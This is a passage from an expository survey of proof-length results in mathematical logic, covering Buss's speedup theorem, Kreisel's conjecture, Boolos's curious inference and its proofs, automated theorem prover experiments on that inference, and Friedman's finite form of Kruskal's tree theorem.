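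The same method shows that, for fixed k, the numbers n for which A(S^n 0) has a k-step proof consist of a finite set and finitely many arithmetic progressions. If A(x) is the formula "x is prime", there can be no infinite progressions, because an infinite progression a, a + d, a + 2d, ... that starts with a prime a also contains a + ad = a(1 + d), which is composite. So for each k, PA* can prove only finitely many numbers prime within k steps.

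Unbounded speedup follows. Second-order arithmetic proves Con(PA*), so it proves every finite consistency statement for PA* in the same number of steps. If PA* could also prove all of them within a fixed number of steps, then by Parikh's theorem it would prove Con(PA*). Parikh published the argument for second-order over first-order arithmetic in 1973 and extended it to the higher orders in his 1986 introduction to Gödel's note.

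Krajíček took a different route, from steps to symbols. If a system of linear equations has a solution in natural numbers, it has one that is not too large. He used this to show that, with at most one unary function symbol and no other function symbols, a sentence of s symbols that has a k-step proof has a k-step proof of at most

2^(2^(c(k + s)))

symbols, for some constant c. Any sufficiently large lower bound on size now becomes a lower bound on steps. Let f(n) be the tower of height n. Every proof of Con_T(f(n)) in T has at least f(n)^ε symbols, while the sentence itself has only of order n symbols, even with numerals written as strings of S's. For any fixed k, the tower eventually outgrows the double exponential, so no fixed k is enough for all n.

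The method also works for set theory, whose language has no function symbols. GB proves Con_ZF(2_n) in a number of steps polynomial in n, but the number of steps in any ZF proof of it is at least an exponential tower of height n − c, for some constant c.

When + and · are function symbols, terms can branch and neither method works. Substituting t for x in x + x copies t twice, and repeated substitution can build enormous terms that linear equations can't describe. Warren Goldfarb showed in 1981 that no program can solve the resulting matching problem, called second-order unification, for arbitrary function symbols. William Farmer showed that a program can solve it if all the function symbols are unary. Vladimir Orevkov, and independently Krajíček and Pudlák, proved that no program can decide in general whether a given skeleton belongs to a proof of a given sentence. Buss showed in 1991 that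 for one version of the sequent calculus, no program can decide even whether a given formula has a proof of at most n steps.

Pudlák points out that this last result does not rule out every bound on size. In pure logic, if a sentence has an n-step proof, then it also has a proof whose size is bounded by a primitive recursive function of the sentence and n. But this smaller proof may need more than n steps, so one cannot always minimize both measures at once.

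### Buss's theorem

In its 1994 form, Buss's theorem states that for every i there are Π1 sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... and a number k such that

- Z_i proves every φ_j,
- Z_{i+1} proves every φ_j in at most k steps, and
- no fixed number of steps is enough to prove every φ_j in Z_i.

Buss remarks that the finite consistency statements for Z_i, though obvious candidates, do not seem to work. They have the first two properties, but the third is a problem because large proofs in Z_i may still have few lines once the language has + and ·. In one formalization they do, as the theorem on Diophantine equations shows.

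Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Yuri Matiyasevich completed this theorem in 1970. Take any set of natural numbers whose members a program can list. Then there are polynomials P and Q such that n belongs to the set exactly when the equation

P(n, z_1, ..., z_r) = Q(n, z_1, ..., z_r)

has a solution in natural numbers. Now suppose that PA has every true equation for the sum or product of two particular numbers as an axiom. To prove that n belongs to the set, write down a solution and evaluate both sides. The polynomials are fixed, so this takes a fixed number of additions and multiplications, each of which is an axiom, however large the numbers are. The whole proof has a fixed number of steps.

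The primes are such a set, so this version of PA can prove within some fixed number of steps that any given prime is prime. PA* cannot do this. The numbers n for which Con_PA(n) holds also form such a set, because a program can check any finite consistency statement. PA can prove that Con_PA(n) is equivalent to the equation having a solution. This version of PA therefore proves each Con_PA(n) within a fixed number of steps, and a stronger theory can shorten these proofs by at most that many.

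Buss instead used sentences that assert that their own proofs are long. His 2021 talk lists the ingredients, and one can assemble them as follows for a schematic formalization of Z_i. Gödel's technique supplies a formula Φ(x) for which Z_i proves that, for every x,

Φ(x) holds exactly when the sentence Φ(x), with the numeral for x filled in, has no proof in Z_i of at most x steps.

Let φ_j be Φ(j).

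1. *The proofs in Z_i are long.* As with the googolplex sentence, a proof of φ_j within the limit would let Z_i prove ¬φ_j as well, by checking that proof. Z_i is consistent, so φ_j is true, and every proof of it in Z_i has more than j steps.

2. *The proofs in Z_{i+1} are short.* Z_{i+1} proves Con(Z_i) and can repeat the argument of step 1 for an arbitrary x. It thus proves "for every x, Φ(x)" by a single fixed proof. An axiom allows it to pass from "for every x" to the numeral for j, and modus ponens gives φ_j. That adds two steps, whatever j is.

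3. *Z_i does prove φ_j.* This is harder than it was for the googolplex sentence, where PA could check all the candidates one by one. Here there are infinitely many candidates. But if φ_j had a proof of at most j steps, it would have one whose formulas are nested only to a depth of about c·j, by Krajíček's bound. Z_i can define truth for formulas up to this depth and prove that such a proof leads to a true conclusion. So Z_i proves that if φ_j has a proof of at most j steps, then φ_j holds. If φ_j holds, however, it has no such proof. Z_i concludes that there is no such proof, and this is equivalent to φ_j.

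As j grows, the truth definition in step 3 has to cover deeper formulas, so the proofs in Z_i become longer. Unlike the lower bound for finite consistency, step 1 does not require an estimate of how long it takes to verify a proof, because a contradiction of any length is enough.

Buss uses the theorem on Diophantine equations to put the φ_j in Π1 form and to obtain the constant k. The theorem turns "there is a proof of Φ(x) with at most x steps" into "this equation has a solution". Each φ_j then states that an equation P(j, z_1, ..., z_r) = Q(j, z_1, ..., z_r) has no solution. These sentences differ only in the numeral for j, so they all follow from one general theorem of Z_{i+1}.

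The proof fails for the padded version of PA at step 3, because the axioms do not come from finitely many patterns and the depth bound no longer holds. Steps 1 and 2 still work, and step 1 implies that φ_3 has no proof of at most three steps. But every theorem of padded PA has a three-step proof, so φ_3 is not a theorem. It is true but unprovable, like Gödel's sentence of 1931. The depth bound does still hold if the true sums and products are added as axioms, because these axioms contain no connectives or quantifiers.

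### A proof without self-reference

Buss gave a second proof that uses no self-referential sentences and loosely follows a 1981 method of Richard Statman's. Pudlák states a general theorem that he credits to Statman and Buss. If a theory T has finitely many axiom schemas and neither proves nor refutes a sentence α, then there are a number k and an infinite set of sentences such that T + α proves each of them in at most k steps, but no fixed number of steps is enough to prove each of them in T.

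This result is the analogue of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem for proof steps, with a weaker hypothesis. Their theorem requires T + ¬α to be undecidable, while this one only requires it to be consistent, so even decidable theories such as fragments of Presburger arithmetic can have unbounded speedup.

The depth argument gives a short proof for strictly schematic calculi. Let ψ_n be the sentence 0 = 0 with 2n negation signs in front.

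1. In a consistent schematic theory U, no fixed number of steps is enough to prove every ψ_n. Suppose ψ_n has a k-step proof, and 2n is larger than c·k. The most general proof with the same skeleton ends in a formula nested to a depth of at most c·k. So its last line consists of r negation signs, with r at most c·k, followed by a letter X that can stand for any closed formula. Putting 0 = 0 for X gives a proof of r negations of 0 = 0. Putting ¬(0 = 0) for X gives a proof of r + 1 negations of it. These contradict each other, so U is inconsistent.

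2. T + α proves "α or ψ_n" in three steps, from α.

3. If T proved every "α or ψ_n" within m steps, then T + ¬α would prove every ψ_n within m steps plus a constant. By step 1 it can't, because T + ¬α is consistent.

With T = Z_i and α = Con(Z_i), this gives unbounded speedup of Z_{i+1} over Z_i, and + and · cause no difficulty. But it would be odd to count this as a discovery about arithmetic, because the long proofs in Z_i only introduce pairs of negation signs. Many logicians think purely propositional reasoning should not count toward a proof's length, so some textbook calculi take every tautology as an axiom. In such a calculus the speedup disappears, because "α or ψ_n" follows by modus ponens from 0 = 0 and the tautology "if 0 = 0, then α or ψ_n", and T needs three steps, just as T + α does.

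Buss proves his own result for every "weakly schematic" formalization of higher-order arithmetic, a class wider than the schematic systems, so it does not depend on this sort of bookkeeping. A weakly schematic calculus may take all tautologies as axioms, although no finite list of patterns produces them. It may also include all generalizations of its axioms, formed by putting any number of "for every x" quantifiers in front. In both of his proofs, the difficulty therefore has to come from something other than the connectives. This seems manageable in the self-referential proof, since PA can define truth for formulas with any number of connectives, given a bound on how deeply the quantifiers are nested.

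The theorem also covers formalizations in the language of primitive recursive arithmetic, whose many function symbols allow far more complicated terms than PA has. Parikh's and Krajíček's methods, which work by solving for the terms, do not obviously extend to these formalizations.

### Kreisel's conjecture

Parikh's theorem about PA* confirms a special case of a conjecture of Kreisel's. For PA in its usual language, with + and · as function symbols, the conjecture states:

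If there is a k such that PA proves φ(S^n 0) in at most k steps for every n, then PA proves that φ(x) holds for every x.

The idea is that a short proof cannot make use of every S in a very long numeral. Pudlák sketches the argument for theories with finitely many axioms, a case Tohru Miyatake settled in 1980. Pudlák starts with a k-step proof of φ(S^n 0), removes the cuts, and finds the most general proof with the resulting skeleton, treating the numeral as unknown. That proof ends in φ(t) for some term t of at most L symbols, where L depends on φ and k but not on n. If n is larger than L, t is too short to be S^n 0, so it must be a shorter string of S's followed by a variable y, and the proof works for every value of y. This covers all sufficiently large numbers, and the finitely many remaining cases have proofs by assumption.

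For full PA, the argument fails to bound the terms. Matthias Baaz proposed a programme for overcoming this, and he and Pudlák carried it out in 1993 for a fragment of PA with only existential induction. *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture* describes the conjecture as an open problem, and nobody appears to have settled it for PA since.

Baaz observed that the conjecture would give unbounded speedup directly. Suppose the conjecture holds for T, and choose a formula φ(x) such that T proves φ(n) for each number n but does not prove "for every x, φ(x)". The finite consistency statement Con_T(x) is a typical choice. If we add "for every x, φ(x)" to T as an axiom, every φ(n) follows in a constant number of steps. If T alone could prove every φ(n) within some fixed number of steps, the conjecture would imply that T proves the general statement, which it does not. Parikh's speedup theorem follows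 by applying this argument to PA*, for which he had proved the conjecture.

A proof of Kreisel's conjecture for PA would show that finite consistency statements need an unbounded number of steps in PA. Buss's theorem gives the speedup without assuming the conjecture, but for different sentences. The conjecture is also more sensitive to the choice of axioms than his theorem is. It is false for PA with all true sums and products as axioms, because that version proves every Con_PA(n) within a fixed number of steps but does not prove Con(PA). The two versions of PA have the same theorems, so the difference comes from how much a single line can establish about large terms and has little to do with logical strength.

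### Finite consistency measured in steps

The consistency statement can also count steps. Let Con^step_T(n) be the sentence that no proof in T of at most n *steps* ends in a contradiction. There are infinitely many candidate proofs of at most n steps, so T cannot establish the sentence by checking them all. Buss reports that Pudlák's polynomial upper bound still holds, meaning that T has proofs of Con^step_T(n) whose size in symbols is polynomial in n. The proof of this bound uses unification to limit the complexity of the formulas that an n-step contradiction needs.

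No comparable lower bound is known. Buss asks how many steps T needs to prove Con^step_T(n) when T is PA, primitive recursive arithmetic or a weak theory such as S_2^1, and in particular whether it needs at least n^ε. Friedman and Pudlák's argument breaks down where T verifies a short proof of the self-referential sentence, because T has to check that proof symbol by symbol. If the proof has few lines but enormous terms, the verification may take far more than n steps, and the resulting contradiction is then too long for Con^step_T(n) to exclude.

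Buss adds that such a lower bound can fail for some formalizations of PA. It fails for the padded formalization, in which Con^step_T(n) has a three-line proof whenever it is a theorem.

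## Boolos's curious inference

The googolplex sentence has a definite lower bound on the length of its proofs only because the sentence itself includes that bound. In *A curious inference* (1987), the American logician George Boolos gave an example that also has a definite lower bound but doesn't mention proofs or consistency. It has five premises and a conclusion that follows from them, all in first-order logic. Every first-order derivation of the conclusion has more symbols than anyone could ever write down, but a second-order derivation takes a page or two.

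### Five premises and a conclusion

The vocabulary consists of a name e, a function s with one input, a function f with two inputs, and a property D. The premises are

1. ∀n f(n, e) = s(e)
2. ∀y f(e, s(y)) = s(s(f(e, y)))
3. ∀n ∀y f(s(n), s(y)) = f(n, f(s(n), y))
4. D(e)
5. ∀x (D(x) → D(s(x)))

and the conclusion is

D(f(s(s(s(s(e)))), s(s(s(s(e)))))).

Premises 1 to 3 define f. If the second input is e, the value is s(e), whatever the first input is. If the first input is e, each s in the second input adds two s's to the value. In all other cases, f(s(n), s(y)) equals f(n, f(s(n), y)). Premises 4 and 5 state that e has the property D, and that s(x) has it whenever x does. The conclusion is that one particular value of f has the property D.

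If we read e as the number 1 (Boolos wrote 1) and s as "the next number", then s(s(s(s(e)))) is 5 and the conclusion is D(f(5, 5)). If the premises included induction for D, the proof would take two steps: D holds of everything, so it holds of f(5, 5). But they don't, and "D holds of everything" does not follow from them. For example, the domain could contain the positive integers and one extra object ∞, which s maps to itself and which lacks D. One can define f on this domain so that all five premises hold. A proof therefore has to show that f(5, 5) can be reached from e by applying s.

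### How large f(5, 5) is

On the positive integers, the first three premises become f(n, 1) = 2, f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2 and f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)). We can compute f row by row.

- Row 1 starts at 2 and goes up by 2 each time, so f(1, x) = 2x.
- In row 2, each value is row 1 applied to the value before it. Row 2 therefore doubles each time, and f(2, x) = 2^x.
- In row 3, each value is 2 raised to the power of the value before it, so f(3, x) is the tower of height x.
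- In row 4, each value is a tower whose height is the value before it.

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 2^65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | tower of height 65,536 | tower of height f(4, 4) |
| f(5, x) | 2 | 4 | f(4, 4) | f(4, f(4, 4)) | f(4, f(5, 4)) |

For instance, f(4, 3) = f(3, f(4, 2)) = f(3, 4) = 65,536, and f(4, 4) = f(3, 65,536), which is the tower of height 65,536. The observable universe is usually estimated to contain about 10^80 atoms, a number between f(3, 4) and f(3, 5).

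In row 5, f(4, 4) is only the third value. To get the fourth, f(5, 4), one starts with 2 and, f(4, 4) − 1 times, replaces the current number with a tower of that height. Getting f(5, 5) takes f(5, 4) − 1 replacements, again starting from 2. Functions that grow in this way are called Ackermann functions, after the logician Wilhelm Ackermann. They are computable, but f(n, n) eventually exceeds every primitive recursive function of n.

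### The obvious proof

A first-order derivation can compute the value of f and then apply premise 5 until it gets there. The method is practical for small inputs. To prove D(f(2, 2)), one first computes

f(s(e), s(e)) = f(e, f(s(e), e)) = f(e, s(e)) = s(s(f(e, e))) = s(s(s(e))),

using premises 3, 1, 2 and 1 in turn. Premise 4 gives D(e), and three uses of premise 5 give D(s(e)), D(s(s(e))) and D(s(s(s(e)))). The proof of D(f(3, 3)) needs fifteen uses of premise 5, since f(3, 3) = 16.

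Benzmüller and Kerber point out in *A Lost Proof* that the same method proves Boolos's conclusion with f(5, 5) − 1 applications of modus ponens. The completeness theorem for first-order logic guarantees that every valid inference has a derivation, but nobody could carry this one out. It remains to show that every other first-order derivation is also too long.

### Two lower bounds

Ketland (2022), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes Boolos's statement of his result. Boolos showed that every derivation of the conclusion in M, the system of Benson Mates's textbook *Elementary Logic*, has at least as many symbols as the value of an exponential stack of 64K twos. Here 64K means 65,536, so the bound is f(4, 4). Boolos warns against confusing it with 2^64K, which is only f(3, 5).

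Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) give a much larger figure in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, where they say Boolos showed that the number of modus ponens steps is comparable to f(5, 5). The two figures are compatible because they concern different proof systems. The larger one applies to calculi without the cut rule, and so without lemmas. Mates's system is a natural-deduction calculus, in which any derived line can serve as a lemma.

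The cut-free figure follows from the earlier argument about a property closed under successor. If a cut-free proof omitted the instance of premise 5 for some number i below f(5, 5), interpreting D(x) as "x is at most i" would make all its assumptions true and its conclusion false. A cut-free proof therefore needs at least f(5, 5) − 1 instances of premise 5, as many as the obvious proof uses.

This argument fails for proofs with lemmas, since one lemma can replace many uses of premise 5. For instance, "for every x, if D(x) then D(s(s(s(s(x)))))" covers four steps at once and applies to any x. Proofs can be shortened much further in a language with addition, where the formulas for definable segments allow short proofs about towers.

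Cut elimination limits these savings, because it turns a proof of m symbols into a cut-free proof whose length is at most a tower of height c·m, for some constant c. The cut-free proof has at least f(5, 5) − 1 lines, and f(5, 5) is itself a tower of height f(4, f(5, 4) − 1). So m must be at least about f(4, f(5, 4) − 1) divided by c. For any c of ordinary size, this is far more than f(4, 4), so Boolos's figure is a conservative lower bound.

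The calculation also shows why the example uses fives and not fours. The obvious proof of D(f(4, 4)) is already far too long to write out. But f(4, 4) is a tower of height 65,536, so the same reasoning shows only that a proof with lemmas needs about 65,536/c symbols, which doesn't rule out a proof that fits in a short book.

Lemmas do not provide a shortcut in M, because Boolos's bound covers every derivation in M, whatever lemmas it uses. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, argue that lemmas would not help because the lemma one needs quantifies over properties, which first-order logic cannot express. That is true of the lemmas in the second-order proof, but it does not rule out a shortcut through first-order lemmas.

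### The short proof

The second-order proof shows, without computing f(5, 5), that applying f to objects reachable from e always gives another object reachable from e. The version below follows Ketland's arrangement of Boolos's argument, with some changes of notation.

A set is inductive if it contains e and contains s(x) whenever it contains x. By comprehension, there is a set N of exactly the objects that belong to every inductive set.

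1. *N is part of every inductive set.* This is immediate from the definition.

2. *N is inductive.* Every inductive set contains e, so N does too. If x belongs to every inductive set, then so does s(x).

3. *N contains s(s(s(s(e)))).* This takes four applications of step 2.

4. *Everything in N has the property D.* By premises 4 and 5, the set of objects with property D is inductive, so by step 1 it includes all of N.

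It remains to prove that f(5, 5) is in N. For any object x, let G_x be the set of all y for which f(x, y) is in N. The proof shows by induction on x that if x is in N, then G_x includes all of N. Each stage of this induction contains an induction on y.

5. *G_e includes all of N.* By premise 1, f(e, e) = s(e), which is in N, so e is in G_e. If y is in G_e, then f(e, y) is in N. By premise 2, f(e, s(y)) is s(s(f(e, y))), which is also in N, so s(y) is in G_e. Hence G_e is inductive, and by step 1 it includes all of N.

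6. *If G_x includes all of N, so does G_{s(x)}.* By premise 1, f(s(x), e) = s(e), so e is in G_{s(x)}. Suppose that y is in G_{s(x)}, which means that f(s(x), y) is in N. Since G_x includes all of N, it contains f(s(x), y), so f(x, f(s(x), y)) is in N. By premise 3, this object is f(s(x), s(y)), so s(y) is in G_{s(x)}. Hence G_{s(x)} is inductive and includes all of N.

7. *N is closed under f.* Let H be the set of all x for which G_x includes all of N. Steps 5 and 6 show that H is inductive, so H includes all of N. Therefore f(x, y) is in N whenever x and y are.

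8. By step 3, s(s(s(s(e)))) is in N. By step 7, f(5, 5) is in N, and by step 4 it has the property D.

The number 5 matters only in steps 3 and 8. To prove D(f(10, 10)), one would apply step 2 five more times and change nothing else except the length of the numerals. The proof also does not assume that different numbers have different successors or that e is not a successor, so it would still work if applying s repeatedly led back to e.

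Boolos's own sketch differs in that he introduces the set E of objects that are in N and have the property D, and shows that f(x, y) is in E whenever x and y are in N. He uses five instances of comprehension, which define N, E, and counterparts of H, G_e and G_{s(x)}. In 2005 Ketland judged that the derivation fills less than a page without abbreviations, and in 2022 he estimated that a fully formal version would take a few pages.

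Comprehension is essential to this proof. The definition of N quantifies over all sets, and the proof then applies it to G_x and H, whose own definitions refer to N. Benzmüller and Kerber show that replacing the quantifier over sets with the single property that defines H would make the definition of N circular, because H is itself defined from N. The restricted comprehension of ACA_0 isn't enough to form N using the original definition, because it covers only formulas that do not quantify over sets.

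### A huge gap with a computable bound

Several of these writers present the inference as an illustration of Gödel's 1936 theorem. It illustrates his general observation that a higher-order logic can greatly shorten proofs of what a lower-order logic already proves, but not super-recursive speedup, which no single theorem can show.

Even the whole family D(f(n, n)), for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, falls short of it. The second-order proofs have size polynomial in n, while the first-order proofs, even with lemmas, grow faster than every primitive recursive function. If a primitive recursive function h(n) bounded the size of the first-order proofs, cut elimination would give cut-free proofs no longer than a tower of height c·h(n), which is also primitive recursive in n. But the cut-free proofs have at least f(n, n) − 1 lines, and f(n, n) outgrows every primitive recursive function. The saving is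 therefore far greater than the tower-sized savings of GB over ZF.

The speedup still has a computable bound, because second-order logic with comprehension proves no new first-order validities. A first-order sentence that is not valid fails in some structure. If the set variables range over all sets of elements of that structure, every instance of comprehension holds and the sentence still fails, so second-order logic does not prove it. Second-order logic is in this sense a conservative extension of first-order logic, and a program can compute a bound on the speedup for conservative extensions with checkable proofs.

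Gödel's hierarchy differs from Boolos's example because each of its systems proves arithmetical sentences that the previous one does not. It also starts from first-order arithmetic (PA), which already has induction. If PA had an extra symbol for D and induction for formulas containing it, PA would prove Boolos's conclusion in a few lines. The inference requires a very long proof in first-order logic without axioms for induction or sets, and we can infer little from it about how long proofs in PA have to be.

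Unlike the asymptotic bounds for finite consistency statements, Boolos's example gives a specific number for an inference that fits on six lines.

### Boolos's moral

*Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) quotes a passage in which Boolos observes that we readily recognize his inference as valid. He takes this as about the best evidence one could want that the usual systems of first-order logic, even as idealizations, do not adequately describe how the mind recognizes logical consequence. His claim concerns inferences whose premises and conclusion are all first-order. Every valid inference of this kind has a first-order derivation, but nobody could have gone through the derivation of this one, so it can't explain how we recognize the inference as valid.

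One can object that people who quickly see that the inference is valid are relying on induction, which is not among its premises. Someone who knows some mathematics reads e as 1, notices that D holds of 1 and that whenever D holds of a number it holds of the next, and concludes that D holds of every number. With induction for D as a sixth premise, the inference has a short first-order proof, so this person may have recognized a different and much easier inference. Benzmüller and Kerber remark that someone who did not know the induction principle would have almost no chance of inventing the trick in Boolos's proof. Our quick recognition may therefore reflect training in arithmetic more than a general ability to see that an inference is valid.

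The reply is that people can repair the argument when someone points out the gap. If told that the domain may contain things other than numbers, they can answer that D still holds of everything one reaches from e by applying s, and that applying f to such things gives only more of them. This is the second-order proof in outline. Training explains how people learned to reason like this, but their reasoning is still not a first-order derivation from the five premises, which is all that Boolos's negative conclusion requires.

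Boolos's example does not show that human reasoning is second-order. One can treat second-order logic with comprehension as a first-order theory with two kinds of variables, one for objects and one for sets, and with the instances of comprehension as axioms. First-order rules then yield the short proof too. So the example counts against the idea that we recognize consequences by applying first-order rules to the premises alone, but we may still apply such rules to the premises together with general beliefs about sets or numbers.

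Ketland added examples that need no knowledge of fast-growing functions. In one, if 100 people each live in exactly one of 99 houses, then at least two of them share a house. Non-mathematicians told Ketland that inferences like this are obvious. First-order logic can express the numbers without treating them as objects, for instance by stating that there is a person x₁, a different person x₂ and so on. Ketland thought the shortest derivation in this form would probably have more than 10^8 symbols.

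This answers the worry about mathematical training, but the evidence about length is much weaker than Boolos's. The figure of 10^8 is an estimate, and Ketland does not prove a lower bound. He also notes that in 1987 Buss found polynomial-size proofs of the corresponding propositional formulas, with an upper bound of about n^20. For n = 100 that bound is 10^40, which is too large to write out in practice but tiny compared with f(4, 4).

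Ketland uses Boolos's inference to argue against nominalists, who deny that numbers, sets and functions exist and so have to explain why mathematics is so useful. The philosopher Hartry Field proposed that mathematics is conservative, meaning that it only gives shorter routes to conclusions that already follow from nominalist premises. Ketland objects that for inferences like Boolos's, the nominalist route is too long to follow in practice. He argues that a nominalist therefore has no acceptable reason to believe that these inferences are valid. The nominalist could try to skip the long derivation by relying on a general proof that second-order logic is conservative, but the proof given above uses structures and their subsets, which are the kind of objects a nominalist rejects.

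### Machine-checked versions

In 2007 Christoph Benzmüller and Chad Brown checked Boolos's short proof in Omega and Mizar, two proof assistants (programs that verify each step of a human-written proof). Their versions followed Boolos's sketch at about the same level of detail.

Ketland published two versions of the proof for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL in 2022. One stays close to Boolos and has eighteen lemmas. For the other, Ketland wrote an ordinary mathematical proof with fourteen lemmas, then translated each into Isabelle. Four of the fourteen establish the basic facts about N and D, three show that G_e is inductive, and five show that H is inductive. The last two state that N is closed under f and that f(5, 5) has property D. Isabelle's automatic methods verified each lemma quickly, but Ketland supplied the definitions, the lemmas and their order.

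### What automatic provers found by themselves

An automatic theorem prover has to find a proof given only the premises and the conclusion. In 2001 Benzmüller and Kerber thought that provers were very far from being able to do this for Boolos's inference. Provers for higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic, usually find the sets they need by filling in set variables that already occur in the problem. Boolos's problem is first-order and contains no such variables. Adding instances of comprehension would make short proofs possible, but there are infinitely many instances, and the search would branch enormously.

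Benzmüller, Fuenmayor, Alexander Steen and Geoff Sutcliffe returned to the problem in 2022. They found that higher-order provers still could not solve it unaided. They then supplied two definitions:

- ind(X) means that X contains e, and contains s(x) whenever it contains x.
- p(x, y) means that f(x, y) belongs to every set X with ind(X).

Above, ind(X) means that X is inductive, and p(x, y) means that f(x, y) lies in N. The experimenters also tried a single definition of p, with the meaning of ind written out inside it. In other runs they replaced the definitions with comprehension axioms, which state that the defined relations exist. Each prover had 300 seconds of processor time.

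| Help supplied | Provers that succeeded | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | |
| two definitions | E, Zipperposition, Leo-III | 13.8 s, 85.7 s, 231.0 s |
| two comprehension axioms | Leo-III | 215.8 s |
| one definition | E | 0.3 s |
| one comprehension axiom | E | 0.2 s |

An anonymous reviewer also obtained a proof with the prover Vampire, using a special parameter setting. The paper's introduction also mentions a proof by a fifth prover, cvc5, but the detailed results do not.

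Benzmüller and colleagues analysed the proof that E found from the two definitions, because it was the easiest to read. E had discovered and proved these lemmas:

- The set of objects with property D is inductive.
- For every x, e is in G_x.
- G_e is inductive.
- If G_x is inductive, so is G_{s(x)}.
- If G_x, G_{s(x)} and a set Y are all inductive, then f(s(x), s(s(s(s(e))))) is in Y.

G_e is inductive, so applying the fourth lemma four times shows that G_x is inductive for x = 2, 3, 4 and 5. The last lemma, with x = 4 and Y the set of objects with property D, then gives D(f(5, 5)). E's version of this final part is a proof by contradiction, which the paper turns into a direct proof.

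Boolos proves that N is closed under f for all inputs, which requires induction on x and therefore the set H. E's proof only needs x to go from 1 to 5, so it applies the fourth lemma four times and doesn't introduce H. For f(n, n) this would take n − 1 applications, which would add negligible length compared with what the definitions save.

In *Automation of Boolos' Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (2025), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues repeat the experiment in Isabelle using Sledgehammer, a tool that passes problems to several external provers. Sledgehammer times out when given only the premises, but succeeds when also given one or two definitions. Z3, Vampire, Zipperposition, E and Leo-II all report proofs with two definitions. Isabelle's own first-order proof method, metis, then reconstructs the proof from the premises and definitions, so first-order reasoning is enough to finish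 the proof once the definitions have named the right sets.

The same work drops the assumption about G_{s(x)} from the last lemma on E's list, which then states that if G_x and Y are inductive, f(x, s(s(s(s(e))))) is in Y. This can't be generalized to "f(x, y) is in Y for every y", since y might be an object like ∞ that is not reachable from e. Isabelle's search program Nitpick finds a counterexample.

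How impressive the provers' success is depends on how much of the proof the two definitions already contain. Benzmüller and colleagues call the definitions shorthand notations and credit Boolos's ingenuity with supplying the lemmas. But the central idea of the short proof is to define N and ask whether the values of f lie in it, and p already contains this idea. The provers still had to find the right statements about p and work out how they fit together, which the researchers had not expected them to manage.

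Humans still had to invent the definitions. Benzmüller and colleagues attribute this to provers avoiding cuts. Introducing p means proving the lemma "there is a relation p such that p(x, y) holds exactly when f(x, y) lies in N" and then using it, which is a cut. The lemma is trivial to prove, but a search without cuts never reaches it because it isn't part of the theorem. Avoiding cuts keeps the search manageable in most problems, but here it rules out every proof short enough to find.

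The researchers suggest a recipe for finding such definitions automatically. When the premises define a function by recursion, as premises 1 to 3 do, a prover could introduce two definitions, one for the smallest set closed under the basic operations and one for the relation that holds when the function's value lies in that set. They concluded in 2022 that full automation seemed within reach, and they thought machine learning might help choose which definitions to introduce. But they had not yet implemented the recipe, so the paper contains no evidence of how well it would work on other problems.

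This had changed little by October 2026. Benzmüller and colleagues reported that provers still generally do not introduce the instances of comprehension that Boolos's inference needs. Higher-order provers can guess parts of a set's definition during a search, which partly substitutes for introducing a lemma, but the technique is generally still far too weak.

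## Ordinary mathematical statements with very long proofs

Logicians made up most of the sentences in the speedup theorems above for the purpose, so those theorems leave open whether long proofs are a problem only for artificial sentences. In a 1983 note, Joel Spencer discussed the claims that short interesting statements are decidable and that short interesting theorems have short proofs. He remarked that mathematicians were only beginning to realise that the second claim might be false. Peccatte (1998) copied the note to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics in *Length of proofs; Parikh; Sazonov*. The best evidence against the second claim comes from a few theorems about trees and colourings, which are all Σ1 sentences and have long proofs for the same reason.

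### Short proofs have small witnesses

Even Robinson arithmetic proves every true Σ1 sentence, by naming a number with the required property (a witness) and verifying that it has the property. When the smallest witness is enormous, this proof is enormous too. But a theory may have a shorter proof that never names the witness, so a lower bound on proof length has to cover those proofs as well.

Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, gives a general argument. He supposes it was already known but knew of no article that developed it. Let ψ(n, y) be a checkable property, and let φ_n be the sentence "there is a y with ψ(n, y)". Let T be the theory whose proof lengths we want to bound, and let S be a theory that proves only true statements, including the reflection principle "every Σ1 theorem of T is true".

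1. Consider a program that takes a text p and a number n and checks whether p is a proof of φ_n in T. If it isn't, the program stops. If it is, the program tries y = 0, 1, 2, ... until it finds one with ψ(n, y).

2. S proves that this program always stops, because the reflection principle guarantees that the search succeeds. So if p proves φ_n, the smallest witness is at most g(p, n), where g is a function that S proves total. We can take g to be increasing.

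3. Suppose that the smallest witness for φ_n, as a function of n, eventually exceeds every function that S proves total. Let f be one of these functions, with f(n) ≥ n, and suppose that φ_n had a proof in T with a code number of at most f(n). The smallest witness would then be at most g(f(n), f(n)). This is also a function of n that S proves total, so for large n the witness is too big.

Every proof of φ_n in T therefore has a code number above f(n) once n is large enough. The choice of coding makes little difference, since f(n) could be replaced by 2^f(n) or an exponential tower of height f(n). A theory that proves "for every n, φ_n" can still prove each φ_n in O(log n) symbols.

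The witnesses have to grow faster than every function that S proves total, and S is stronger than T, so it isn't enough that T fails to prove "for every n, φ_n".

### Friedman's sentence about trees

The trees in this example are finite and have a root. Each vertex has exactly one path down to the root, and we write a ∧ b for the vertex where the paths from vertices a and b first meet. An embedding of one tree in another sends different vertices to different vertices, and sends a ∧ b to the vertex where the paths from the images of a and b first meet.

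Let V be the tree with a root and two vertices attached to it. An embedding may skip vertices, so V embeds in any tree that has a fork. It does not embed in a chain, however long. For any two vertices in a chain, one lies on the other's path to the root, so their meeting point is one of the two, but the upper vertices of V meet at a third vertex, the root.

Joseph Kruskal proved that in every infinite sequence of finite trees, some tree embeds in a later one. PA cannot state this theorem directly, because it is about infinite sequences. Harvey Friedman found a finite form, which Friedman (2006), in *a very exciting claim 1*, states as follows:

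For every k there is an n such that, if T_1, ..., T_n are finite trees and each T_i has at most i + k vertices, then some tree embeds in a later one.

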